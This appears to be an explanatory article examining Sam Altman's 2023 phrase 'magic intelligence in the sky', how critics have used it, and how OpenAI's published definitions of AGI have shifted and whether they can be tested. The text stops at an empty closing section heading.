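# Sam Altman's phrase "magic intelligence in the sky" and OpenAI's definitions of AGI

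## What did Altman tell the Financial Times, and was he describing AGI?

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, used the phrase "magic intelligence in the sky" in an interview that the Financial Times published on 13 November 2023. He was describing what OpenAI sells. OpenAI states its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and people who quote the phrase often take it as Altman's description of that goal.

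Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. McKay, in *OpenAI Says it Knows how to Build AGI*, notes the lack of consensus on exactly where the threshold lies and gives OpenAI's own definition, which requires AI to outperform humans in most economically valuable work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Altman has named it as OpenAI's next aim after AGI.

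ChatGPT runs on large language models, AI systems that learn from text to predict what comes next. Such a model costs money both to train and to run. In training, a huge number of chips process the data for weeks or months. The result is "really just a file of numbers", as Altman said in a March 2026 talk (transcribed by Rev as *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). Running the model to answer a user's question is called inference, and each answer takes much less computing than training. Altman compared training to the 22 years a person spends getting an education, and inference to the second an adult takes to solve a physics problem. The chips, data centres and electricity used for both are called compute.

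Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, providing much of its money, and, as MSPoweruser notes, its exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI's models ran in Microsoft's data centres. In return, Microsoft could build its own products on OpenAI's technology.

### An interview about money

Most of what Altman told the newspaper concerned funding. Microsoft had reportedly invested $10 billion earlier that year at a $29 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals new details about its AI development roadmap and fundraising plans* (2023). Altman said that the partnership was working well and that he expected "to raise a lot more over time" from Microsoft and other investors. When asked whether Microsoft would keep funding OpenAI, he said, "I'd hope so." PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks More Funding for Artificial General Intelligence* quotes him as explaining that there was "a lot of compute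 to build out between here and AGI" and that "training expenses are just huge".

Those expenses kept OpenAI unprofitable. Altman said that revenue had grown well in 2023 but gave no figures. SiliconANGLE cites the technology news site The Information, which put OpenAI's sales in October at a rate of $1.3 billion a year, up from $28 million the year before. Even at the October rate, Microsoft's $10 billion equaled more than seven years of sales. The chief executive of a company in that position has to keep raising money and explaining what it is for.

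Compute was also hard to get even with enough money, because Nvidia's H100 chips, which sold for about $40,000 each, were in short supply. Quartz's *What OpenAI's latest batch of chips says about the future of AI* describes governments and venture capital firms competing with technology companies to buy them. Altman called the shortage a "brutal crunch", but said OpenAI had begun to receive its H100s and that he expected more by the end of the year and an easier 2024. Quartz took the deliveries as a sign that OpenAI was getting closer to AGI, but they are weak evidence of that.

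Shortly before Altman spoke to the Financial Times, OpenAI held its first developer conference on 6 November, which Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella attended, according to Outlook Business. OpenAI presented custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users tailor to their own tasks, and a GPT Store where users could offer them. It planned to eventually share revenue from the store with the makers of the most popular GPTs. Altman used the phrase "magic intelligence in the sky" while trying to explain what connected these and OpenAI's many other products.

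OpenAI's board dismissed Altman within a week of the interview. Fortune's *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East* (2023) quotes a statement that attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". The article also shows how much the compute problem occupied him, as he had been seeking investors for a separate company that would design AI chips to compete with Nvidia's and reduce the cost of running ChatGPT. He soon returned as chief executive.

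### One product and five channels

Altman says people describe OpenAI as having a research lab, an API (which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models), the partnership with Microsoft, "this ChatGPT thing" and now a GPT store. "But those aren't really our products," he says. They are "channels into our one single product, which is intelligence, magic intelligence in the sky". He adds, "I think that's what we're about."

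Altman calls OpenAI's product "intelligence", then describes it more colourfully as "magic intelligence in the sky". He is answering a commercial question about what a company with a lab, a chatbot and a shop sells. He does not use the term AGI in the passage or mention a goal or a future date.

The timing also suggests that "our one single product" was not another name for AGI. In November 2023, customers were already reaching that product through the API and ChatGPT. By Altman's own account, AGI did not yet exist. He said in the same interview that a great deal of compute still lay "between here and AGI", and he thought that parts of the design were missing. SiliconANGLE quotes him calling large models "one of the core pieces" for building AGI, with many other pieces to come on top. He thought the largest gap was a system's ability to work out new knowledge, which he illustrated with Isaac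 Newton.

According to PYMNTS, the Financial Times separately defined AGI as software that matches human intelligence. That definition is rough, but it gives a standard for AGI, which "magic intelligence in the sky" does not. Coverage nonetheless conflated the phrase with AGI almost at once. The Decoder's *OpenAI's big goal is "magic intelligence in the sky"* introduces the phrase as Altman's way of saying AGI, a few paragraphs above the full quotation, in which he uses it to describe a product.

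There is a fair amount of support for The Decoder's reading, though. In the interview, Altman described AGI as OpenAI's purpose. Fox Business' *ChatGPT company OpenAI aiming for 'superintelligence,' as it seeks more Microsoft funding* quotes him as saying that "the vision is to make" AGI, then to "figure out how to make it safe and figure out the benefits". He described his own work as researching "how to build superintelligence" and finding enough compute to do it. His phrase "what we're about" also sounds more like a description of OpenAI's mission than of its products.

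Altman's inclusion of the research lab in his list of channels is also odd because, unlike an API or a chatbot, a lab isn't a way of delivering something to customers. It fits on the list only if "product" means, at least in part, the thing that OpenAI exists to create. On that reading, the models of 2023 were an early and weak form of the product, AGI would be a later form, and the phrase covers every version.

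A later interview lends this some support. In October 2025 the business newsletter Stratechery asked Altman what one idea united a month of product launches and infrastructure deals, which is nearly the question he had set himself in 2023. This time he answered with the goal, saying in *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* that OpenAI was "trying to build very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence". He listed the three terms as if the choice among them hardly mattered, which suggests that he doesn't sharply separate what the company sells from what it is trying to build.

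The most defensible view is that the sentence names a product and that Altman probably regards the product and the goal as one thing at different stages, though the second part is inferred from his other remarks. That inference supports the popular reading less than it may seem to. Even if the product eventually becomes AGI, a definition of AGI would have to distinguish it from GPT-4, and a phrase that covers both cannot do that.

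### What "in the sky" might mean

Altman did not explain "in the sky", so any account of its meaning is interpretation. One plausible reading is the cloud, the industry's ordinary word for computing done in distant data centres and delivered over the internet. This fits the passage well. A customer of ChatGPT or the API owns neither the model nor the H100 chips. The customer's question travels over the network to a data centre (in 2023, one of Microsoft's), which processes it and sends back an answer. The phrase "channels" into something "in the sky" fits that arrangement reasonably well, and "magic" would then describe how it looks to a user who sees none of the machinery.

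But "in the sky" can also mean remote or fanciful, and a listener who already thinks of AGI as a fantasy will hear it that way. The text of the interview does not rule out this meaning, though it would be strange for Altman to have intended it while he was asking investors for billions of dollars.

Altman's later remarks support reading "the sky" as the cloud, or something close to it. In a conversation at Stanford, he compared AI to electricity, according to 李's June 2026 report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则，而智能将成为人类社会的下一代公用事业*. He expected users to stop caring which chip or data centre serves them and to care only whether they can get enough intelligence cheaply enough. He also imagined a subscription that connects all of a person's devices and keeps AI agents working in the background. These remarks can't prove what he had in mind two and a half years earlier,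 but they show that the idea of intelligence supplied from somewhere out of sight came naturally to him.

### Selling intelligence in 2026

Altman has since talked at greater length about intelligence as a product with prices and customers, as one would expect if the word named a product in 2023. The clearest case is his talk in Washington in March 2026, at a summit hosted by the investment company BlackRock; BlackRock's *2026 Infrastructure Summit* (2026) dates the talk to 11 March. He said there that the business of OpenAI and every other model provider "is going to look like selling tokens". Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and suppliers charge by the number of them. He expected intelligence to become a utility like power and water, with customers who "buy it from us on a meter".

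A few minutes earlier, he had said that he wanted to make intelligence "too cheap to meter". The two remarks are hard to reconcile, and Altman conceded that the slogan, which he borrowed from the energy industry, "didn't quite work" the first time. He seems to have meant a price so low that people stop thinking about it. As evidence that prices could fall that far, he estimated that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had dropped about a thousandfold between OpenAI's first reasoning model and GPT-5.4, which came out about 16 months later. Fortune (2026) highlighted another line from the talk, "We want to flood the world with intelligence".

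Altman also spoke at the summit about how capable AI would become, but in different language. Fortune reports that he predicted the cognitive capacity inside data centres could exceed human capacity outside them by late 2028. He also expected a time when heads of companies and governments could no longer do their jobs without heavy use of AI. These forecasts include thresholds, unlike his talk of tokens and meters, which is about supply and price. His 2023 remark about "magic intelligence in the sky" belongs with the talk of supply and price.

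By the summer he had returned to the idea of a single product in almost the old terms. In July 2026, Wallstreetcn's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, by 龙, covered his appearance on the podcast Invest Like the Best. Altman said there that OpenAI wanted to be a platform selling the best, most abundant and most cost-effective AI it could make, which others could build on, and that it did not want to swallow every start-up. He also admitted that the company had strayed from this. Early in 2025, worried that revenue might not keep pace with its purchases of compute, it had spread into consumer applications and media, partly to make use of the chips. He called the year that followed a hard one, took part of the blame, and said that OpenAI had since cut back to its core. So "one single product" has at times described OpenAI's aim more than its actual business.

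In the same conversation, Altman said that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 was near the threshold. The two readings of his phrase are closest here, because by his estimate the product OpenAI was selling by the token had almost become the AGI it was founded to build.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, made the connection explicit in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (31 July 2026), writing that abundant intelligence is part of the company's AGI mission and also of "the economic engine that drives our business". The day before, OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 per cent, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Yet Friar described the product differently from Altman. She wrote that customers "do not buy tokens for their own sake". They want a contract reviewed or software shipped, and the right measure is what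 it costs to get that done. This is in tension with the idea that ChatGPT and OpenAI's other tools are mere channels. If customers pay for the finished job, then the tools that turn raw intelligence into finished jobs are a good part of what OpenAI sells.

### The search for money and compute since 2023

Altman did go on to raise "a lot more", on a scale that the interview had not suggested. Fortune (2024) reported in January 2024 that after his return as chief executive he had revived the chip project and sounded out Microsoft about it, with Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as possible partners. In 2025 OpenAI made the infrastructure deals that prompted Stratechery's question, including agreements with Nvidia, its rival AMD and the cloud company Oracle. About two weeks before the BlackRock summit, OpenAI announced a funding round of $110 billion, eleven times Microsoft's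 2023 investment. Altman's interviewer at the summit pointed out that the largest public share offering in history, by the oil company Aramco, had raised roughly a quarter of that. The interviewer named Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank as strategic partners in the round, but not Microsoft, which Altman had hoped in 2023 would provide the money.

Much of the money goes into Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres. At the summit, Altman said the company was already training a model at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, and that its own inference-only chip should be in use at scale by the end of 2026. He still described OpenAI as "always being capacity constrained". On the podcast in July, he recalled that cloud companies, chipmakers and energy suppliers had told him he was out of his mind when he first brought them his plans. By July, according to 龙, he regretted not making larger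 bets on compute. Friar was more cautious. She wrote that the objective "is not to build the most infrastructure" and that OpenAI should add capacity only to meet credible demand.

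## How have critics used the phrase, and does it support their case?

Altman used "magic intelligence in the sky" to describe what OpenAI sells. Within days journalists were using it to describe what OpenAI hopes to build, and by 2024 a book had used it for something close to a god. Critics complain that technology executives describe AI in religious language, and that AGI is too vague an idea to guide research, investment or policy. The phrase lends some support to the first complaint but very little to the second.

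### How the quotation changed

The change began in November 2023, when The Decoder used the words "or as he puts it" to present the phrase as Altman's name for AGI. The article treated ChatGPT, the API and the GPT store as means of achieving AGI.

Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’* went further in the same week, while Altman was still on OpenAI's board. According to the headline, he had "a cute new name for the Singularity", the imagined moment when machine intelligence grows beyond human understanding and control. The joke works only if the phrase refers to a future event and not to a product a company could sell.

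Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard, quoted Altman correctly. In March 2024 the Harvard Gazette's *It may be neither higher nor intelligence* listed his examples of "fervor in the AI industry", including Altman's description of "his firm's product" as magic intelligence in the sky.

Epstein's book *Tech Agnostic* (2024) uses the phrase much more loosely. In the introduction he writes that tech leaders predict a future in which humanity communes with an "artificial superintelligence", or "magic intelligence in the sky", which they say will be an almost literal god. This attributes Altman's words to several people and turns his description of a product into a prophecy. Altman mentioned neither superintelligence nor a god in the passage the words come from. The Gazette called the book forthcoming, so Epstein may have written this sentence before he gave the more accurate version.

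In September 2025 an Associated Press story by Krysta Fauria, which the National Catholic Reporter carried, returned to nearly the original wording. Fauria wrote that Altman had used the phrase to describe "his company's technology", but she put an "a" in front of it. "A magic intelligence" sounds like a single being that lives in the sky, whereas "magic intelligence" is a substance, like water, that a company can sell by the unit. The neighbouring examples encourage the first reading, since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calls AI "godlike" and the investor Peter Thiel argues that it could help bring about the Antichrist.

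### The complaint about religious language

Epstein warns in the Gazette against projecting "divine goodness" onto what he sees as a very large economic force, one geared toward selling more products and dominating more markets. Altman's actual words fit this warning better than the book's looser paraphrase does, because he was expressing wonder at something with a price, and that combination worries Epstein.

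The book makes the larger claim that technology has become the dominant religion of our time. Epstein defines religion as the institutions, rituals, values and beliefs through which people bind themselves together and find meaning. That definition covers a lot, and he reports that people have suggested Bitcoin, veganism and elk hunting as comparable cases. He answers that technology differs in scale, since billions of people use it almost every minute, while a football team or a brand of sneakers has at most a middling cult. When he asks himself whether he means the comparison literally or as an elaborate metaphor, he jokingly replies "Yes", which leaves the reader unsure what would count as evidence against him.

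Epstein's best evidence comes from people other than Altman. *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an extract adapted from his book, tells the story of Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who registered a church with the American tax authorities for the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski told Wired in 2017 that engineers were going to create what would effectively be a god. He closed the church in 2021 and announced its revival in November 2023, the month of Altman's interview.

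Altman's colourful answer about product lines is weak evidence of faith compared with a registered church. Epstein expects the objection that people who talk this way aren't being serious. He answers it with the example of Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon who regards the resurrection of the dead and the technological singularity as the same thing. Cannon is plainly sincere, but that doesn't show whether Altman is.

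In 2025 Altman told the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson that nothing about the technology felt divine to him. If he meant it, Epstein's sentence about leaders who foresee an almost literal god does not describe him. The warning in the Gazette still applies, because customers can revere a product even if its seller does not.

Critics who want to show that Altman's language is sometimes religious have better evidence than this phrase. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) notes that he has compared starting a tech company to starting a religion. That remark is about companies and doesn't describe AI as divine, but Altman did make the religious comparison himself.

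*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays by Altman and by Dario Amodei, the head of rival company Anthropic. It argues that both men present themselves as exempt from the usual criticism of AGI hype, then hype AGI at length. Amodei says he is put off by AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation". Altman concedes that the story will not be entirely positive, then says the upside is so tremendous that people are obliged to work through the risks. The paper comments that "the prophet does not linger on doubt". Essays that the two men drafted, revised and signed are a fairer basis for this reading than a few words Altman spoke in a conversation about funding.

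Some scholars of religion doubt that exposing a hidden faith achieves much. Suzanne van Geuns, in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), criticises the philosopher Émile Torres for using "secular religion" as an accusation, as if the only task were to rescue people who had been fooled. She regards the term as "not a gotcha but a guidepost", a sign of where people have placed their hopes for a better future. She sees a transfer of ownership, in which companies train models on humanity's shared texts and images, and the resulting intelligence is "proprietary, available for subscription". Van Geuns does not quote Altman's phrase, but it would support her argument rather well, because in the interview he was talking about intelligence as something OpenAI has and other people buy.

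### The complaint that AGI is too vague

Critics were calling AGI vague months before the FT interview. Altman wrote a blog post about AGI early in 2023, and Futurism's *Experts Slam OpenAI's Meaningless New Promises About AGI* collected the reactions. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called the term "a sci-fi marketing ploy" and said AI would improve steadily, with no magic moment when it became AGI. The linguist Emily Bender criticized the post point by point.

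The critics' most developed argument is about research. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that a familiar word makes researchers think they share a goal when they do not. This also weakens their experiments, because if nobody has specified what general intelligence is, nobody can say which result would count against a claim to be approaching it, and a good score on almost any test can pass for progress. The paper gives the example of researchers who took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination", which is far more than the test measured.

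Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think people disagree about AGI partly because they want different things from AI, much as people disagree about fairness or privacy. So they recommend that the field pursue many specific goals, chosen by more kinds of people, rather than settle on one better definition.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that vagueness also makes safety harder to establish. Engineers can test a system with a specific application against the conditions in which it will operate. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI this way.

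The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* (2025) describes AGI as a goal so "abstract and absolute" that it takes priority over every other. It gives the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate impact of data centres because, he said, people were not going to solve climate change anyway and AGI might. The institute argues that people who promised earlier technical fixes at least had to explain how they would work, but that the promise of AGI is enough by itself to justify spending on compute and to excuse governments from regulating the systems already in use.

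AI Now also claims that talk of AGI hides how shallow current models are. That claim is weaker now, because models have improved a great deal since the spring of 2025. The argument about priorities doesn't depend on it, because a goal can crowd out other goals whether it is two years away or fifty.

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call the term "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring abundance. They cite two results in Washington, support for Stargate and a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that the House of Representatives had just passed (the Senate later removed it). They add that definitions of AGI tend to suit the finances of whoever offers them. However, their own examples complicate the charge of vagueness. They quote OpenAI's Charter definition and describe the $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI agreed with Microsoft as much better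 defined. They object there to whose interests the definitions serve.

Will Douglas Heaven compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory, though he admits the analogy is imperfect. His 2025 article for MIT Technology Review, which leaf.dance reposted as *Are you feeling it?*, calls AGI the most important narrative in tech and, to some extent, in the global economy. He therefore thinks people should ask where the idea came from and why it is so compelling.

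Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar practical conclusion without relying on the term's vagueness. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they grant that AGI has no agreed definition but consider this beside the point, because if AGI were as momentous as people claim, its arrival ought to be obvious. They hold that a company's announcement of AGI, on whatever definition, would give businesses and policymakers nothing to act on. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is an awkward exception, because it tied the two companies' rights to the arrival of AGI.

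Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of OpenAI, rejects the premise, arguing in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* that the definition of AGI has been "reasonably clear" for a long time. His May 2023 definition describes a flexible and general intelligence, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to or beyond those of humans. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the people who coined the term, approved this definition, and Peter Voss, who probably coined the term independently, was also content with it.

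Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also proposed tests, as part of a bet that Marcus offered to Elon Musk. A system would have to watch a film and explain the characters' motives and the plot twists, do the same for novels, and cook competently in any kitchen. One of the harder tests was to turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that software can check.

The tests are the best part of Marcus's reply, because an observer could tell whether a system had passed them. The definition alone is less decisive. "Flexible" and "comparable" are open to argument, and although three founders approved the definition, others in the field mean different things by the term. Still, Marcus shows that anyone who wants a usable standard can write one down. He blames the confusion on those who keep changing the standard or decline to state one, and he cites Altman's blog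 as an example. His view of OpenAI is therefore close to that of the other critics, though he disagrees with them about the term.

### A slogan in a fundraising interview

No prominent critic appears to base the charge of vagueness on "magic intelligence in the sky". AI Now, Hanna and Bender, and Heaven make their arguments without quoting it. Gizmodo comes closest, because it mocks the phrase and doubts that OpenAI is close to AGI in the same article, but it also quotes OpenAI's definition in the next paragraph.

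Critics are right not to use the phrase to argue that OpenAI has no definition of AGI. A slogan for a product is poor evidence that the company hasn't defined something else. OpenAI published its Charter definition in 2018, five years before the interview. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise that definition for putting economic value first, which they could not do if OpenAI had never defined AGI.

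The phrase is more useful as evidence of how Altman talked while he was looking for money. He described what investors would be paying for in words that no result could confirm or refute, whereas a claim about exam scores or customer numbers could be checked. He was no more exact about the next model. Asked what GPT-5 would do that GPT-4 could not, he said that predicting this was "a fun guessing game" until OpenAI had trained it, though he added that better prediction mattered for safety.

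Altman had made a more startling pitch in 2019. In *AI Generated Business*, a report for AI Now, the journalist Brian Merchant (2024) recounts an event at which an interviewer asked Altman how OpenAI would make money. Altman said he had no idea. He said OpenAI had made investors "a soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, and he told them he really believed it. Nobody could test that promise until AGI existed, so it is a much better example of an unfalsifiable pitch than the phrase is.

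Merchant argues that OpenAI has tended to invoke AGI at crucial moments in its fundraising. The company put the term at the centre of its Charter in April 2018, two months after it announced Musk's departure and a search for new funders. It used the term again in March 2019, when it created a profit-making arm, and that July in the headline announcing Microsoft's first $1 billion. In 2024, as business customers grew impatient, OpenAI drew up a scale of progress towards human-level AI to share with investors.

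The pattern is suggestive, but Merchant himself points out that OpenAI's January 2023 announcement of the $10 billion partnership, by far the biggest of these deals, did not mention AGI. A company whose stated mission is AGI will mention it often, and a company with OpenAI's costs is nearly always raising money, so the two will often coincide by chance. Merchant's report does not include a comparison with how often OpenAI used the term in quieter months.

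There is also no sign that any particular investor put in money because of "magic intelligence in the sky", a phrase Merchant never quotes. Microsoft, whose money Altman was hoping for, had less need than most investors to be won over by an image, because it stood to profit from nearly any outcome, with or without AGI. By Merchant's account, much of its investment was credits for its own cloud service, and it received a share of OpenAI's sales.

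## What definitions of AGI has OpenAI published, and can they be tested?

OpenAI published one definition of AGI in 2018 and a different one in 2023, and Altman gave a third in 2025. The 2018 definition comes closest to being testable, but an outsider would first have to make several choices that OpenAI has left open.

### The Charter definition

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A chess program that beats every grandmaster would not qualify, because chess makes up almost none of the world's paid work, and TIME accordingly calls generality the key to AGI. A system that only matches people at most paid work would not qualify either.

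OpenAI's Charter does not specify how much autonomy makes a system "highly autonomous". It gives no threshold between a system that drafts a contract for a lawyer to correct and one that runs a legal department unsupervised for a month. A year after the Charter, *The OpenAI Mission*, by two of OpenAI's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, gave the definition as "automated systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. "Automated" is a weaker condition, since payroll software is automated. They probably meant to restate the Charter in plainer words, which suggests that they had no particular degree of autonomy in mind.

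"Humans" is just as ambiguous. The comparison could be with a randomly chosen adult, the average person in an occupation, the best person in it, or whoever would otherwise get the job. A system that performs surgery better than a randomly chosen adult may still be worse than every surgeon. "Outperform" could also mean doing the work better, faster or more cheaply, and a system can easily do one of these without the others.

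The word "most" is the hardest part of the definition to test, because the result depends on what is counted. Suppose an economy has ten occupations and a system outperforms people in six of them, which account for 40 per cent of working hours and 55 per cent of wages. The system outperforms people at most work if we count occupations or wages, but not if we count hours.

| What one counts | Share in which the system beats people | More than half? |
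|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 60% | Yes |
| Wages | 55% | Yes |
| Working hours | 40% | No |

The figures are consistent because an hour of work in the six occupations pays about 1.8 times as much as an hour in the other four. That is a realistic pattern for AI that is better at office work than at cleaning or nursing. The same system therefore counts as AGI when measured by occupations or wages, but not when measured by hours worked.

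Counting by wages also means that a system could stop being AGI without getting any worse. If it drives down the price of the work it does well, pay in those occupations falls. A fall of a quarter would cut their share of all wages from 55 per cent to about 48, which is less than half.

These choices affect when OpenAI must keep a promise in its Charter. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If such a project expected to have the system in the example within two years, counting wages would require OpenAI to stop competing, but counting hours would not.

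Outsiders have tried to test OpenAI's definition. In 2023, Brookings' *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence* compared the Charter definition with a list of the most common jobs in the United States and concluded that AI systems at the time were nowhere near meeting it. That conclusion is old, but the method, which amounts to counting workers, is sound.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, has a more basic objection. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), she asks why economic value should define general intelligence. What counts as valuable work depends on labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and the definition puts productivity ahead of care and ethical judgement. A count by wages, for example, would leave out a daughter's unpaid care for her father. This is a good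 reason to dislike the definition, but it doesn't make the definition untestable. OpenAI could make the median worker in each occupation the point of comparison, require a week of work without supervision, and measure the amount of work in hours. That test would be usable, though expensive to run.

### "Generally smarter than humans"

When the Charter came out, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described it as a plan to make machines smarter than people. That was a loose paraphrase, since the Charter defines AGI by the work that systems do. In February 2023, OpenAI adopted much the same wording itself in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a much-criticized post that defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The company also used those words for its mission on a general page about its work, *Our vision for the future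 of AGI*, so the wording wasn't a slip.

The new wording drops the Charter's references to autonomy and work, and the qualifier "most". Johnson asks, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" She also asks under what conditions, and with what tools and memory. A tester could at least look to the labour market when applying the Charter's definition, but would have to decide what intelligence is before applying the new one.

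The two definitions can also classify the same machine differently. A system that reasons better than any human but can't do physical work might well count as AGI under the 2023 wording. Under the Charter, the answer would depend on how much of the economy's work is physical and, again, on how one counts that work.

Altman may not have wanted a precise threshold for AGI. In the post, he calls the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and expects progress to continue beyond it. He argues for a gradual transition, in which OpenAI releases increasingly strong systems and society adjusts to each one. If the transition is gradual, the exact day a system becomes AGI matters little. But he also asks for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model, and those standards need a threshold.

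### Five levels

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI had divided the road to AGI into five levels, a story that Inquirer's *AGI* also covered. The levels are:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
3. Agents, which can take actions for a user.
4. Innovators, which can help with invention.
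5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organization.

According to Fortune (2024), executives told staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. Level 2 is more specific than anything in the Charter because it includes a comparison group and a condition about tools. The other levels are less specific. One refers to an organization without specifying its size or type, and "help with invention" might describe a good search engine.

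The scale also doesn't mark where AGI begins. It need not be the top level, because a system could outperform people at most paid work, one job at a time, without being able to run a company. Fortune concluded that outsiders had no way of knowing how close Level 2 put OpenAI to AGI. It contrasted the scale with one from researchers at Google DeepMind, which grades how well a system performs. The DeepMind levels are "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman", and the top one requires beating all humans at a wide range of tasks. OpenAI's scale is based on the kind of thing a system does, so a system could in principle reach Level 4 while being poor at Level 3.

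### Altman's doubts about the term

In January 2025, Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", but he did not say which understanding he meant. TIME cited the Charter definition as background, which is reasonable given how old that definition is. His forecast for 2025 was far more modest than that definition. He wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Fortune (2025) reported that two weeks later, as rumours spread that OpenAI had already built AGI, Altman said it had not.

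In *Reflections* Altman also wrote that superintelligence, the next aim, could speed up scientific discovery and so increase abundance. In 2023 he had expected AGI to increase abundance and help with scientific discovery. He had moved some of his hopes for AGI to the stage after it, which makes AGI easier to reach and less significant.

A month later, Altman's *Three Observations* (2025) called AGI "a weakly defined term" but defined it as "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". This definition is weaker than the Charter's in three ways: it requires matching humans rather than outperforming them, it replaces "most" with "many", and it drops autonomy. The system in the worked example would meet it without any argument about hours and wages, and a system that matched people in three occupations out of ten might meet it too. "Increasingly complex"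 describes a trend and sets no threshold for how complex the problems must be.

In the same essay, Altman imagines a software agent and describes it in specific terms. It could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days, but it would need a lot of supervision and would not have the biggest new ideas. An employer could test nearly all of this description. But Altman presents the agent as a virtual co-worker and does not call it AGI.

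By August 2025 he had gone further, telling CNBC, when asked about AGI in connection with OpenAI's new model GPT-5, "I think it's not a super useful term." According to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is ‘not a super useful term’* (2025), his reason was that rapid progress was making the concept harder to define. That is a little surprising, because rapid progress makes a fixed threshold easier to reach. It makes a threshold unclear only if nobody had clearly defined it to begin with.

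### The "AGI era"

OpenAI's official documents have since come to use the term AGI less. The Charter uses it twelve times. In April 2026, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, a new statement of the company's guiding principles, which uses the term twice, once in the mission and once in passing, and doesn't define it. He wrote instead about "truly general AI" and superintelligence. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* uses a different milestone, predicting that within a few years AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress.

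Yet Altman kept saying that AGI was near. 龙 reported that in July 2026 he said GPT-5.6 was near the threshold. That claim assumes a cut-off, so it fits the definitions of 2018 and 2023 much better than the trend he had described in *Three Observations*. According to Information Age, he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, a podcast episode that the news outlet Sources released on 1 September.

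These positions are less contradictory than they seem, because someone can believe that AGI is close and also that reaching it won't matter much. Altman had already called the first AGI just a point on a continuum in 2023. The remark about marketing is harder to reconcile with what OpenAI did two days later.

On 3 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, its president, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the rest of the exchange from the technology site The New Stack. Brockman admitted that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual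 concept". Siegler thinks Brockman was using AGI as the marketing term it had become.

Brockman pointed to more concrete evidence, such as Astra's ability to fill in forms and work through spreadsheets on a computer at superhuman speed. This suggests he was using something like the Charter definition, with "outperform" taken to mean "do faster". He also promoted Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that compares AI with human performance. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, saw meaningful progress towards generalisation in the result but declined to call Astra AGI.

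Some experts who rejected the claim used their own definitions. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, defines AGI as AI that matches all human cognitive abilities, which OpenAI has never required. He promised to eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He may well be right, but a system can fail at many such things and still outperform people at most paid work.

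Johnson doubts that Astra is AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But without an agreed standard, nobody can show that Astra falls short of AGI either.

### Newton and the mathematics of October 2026

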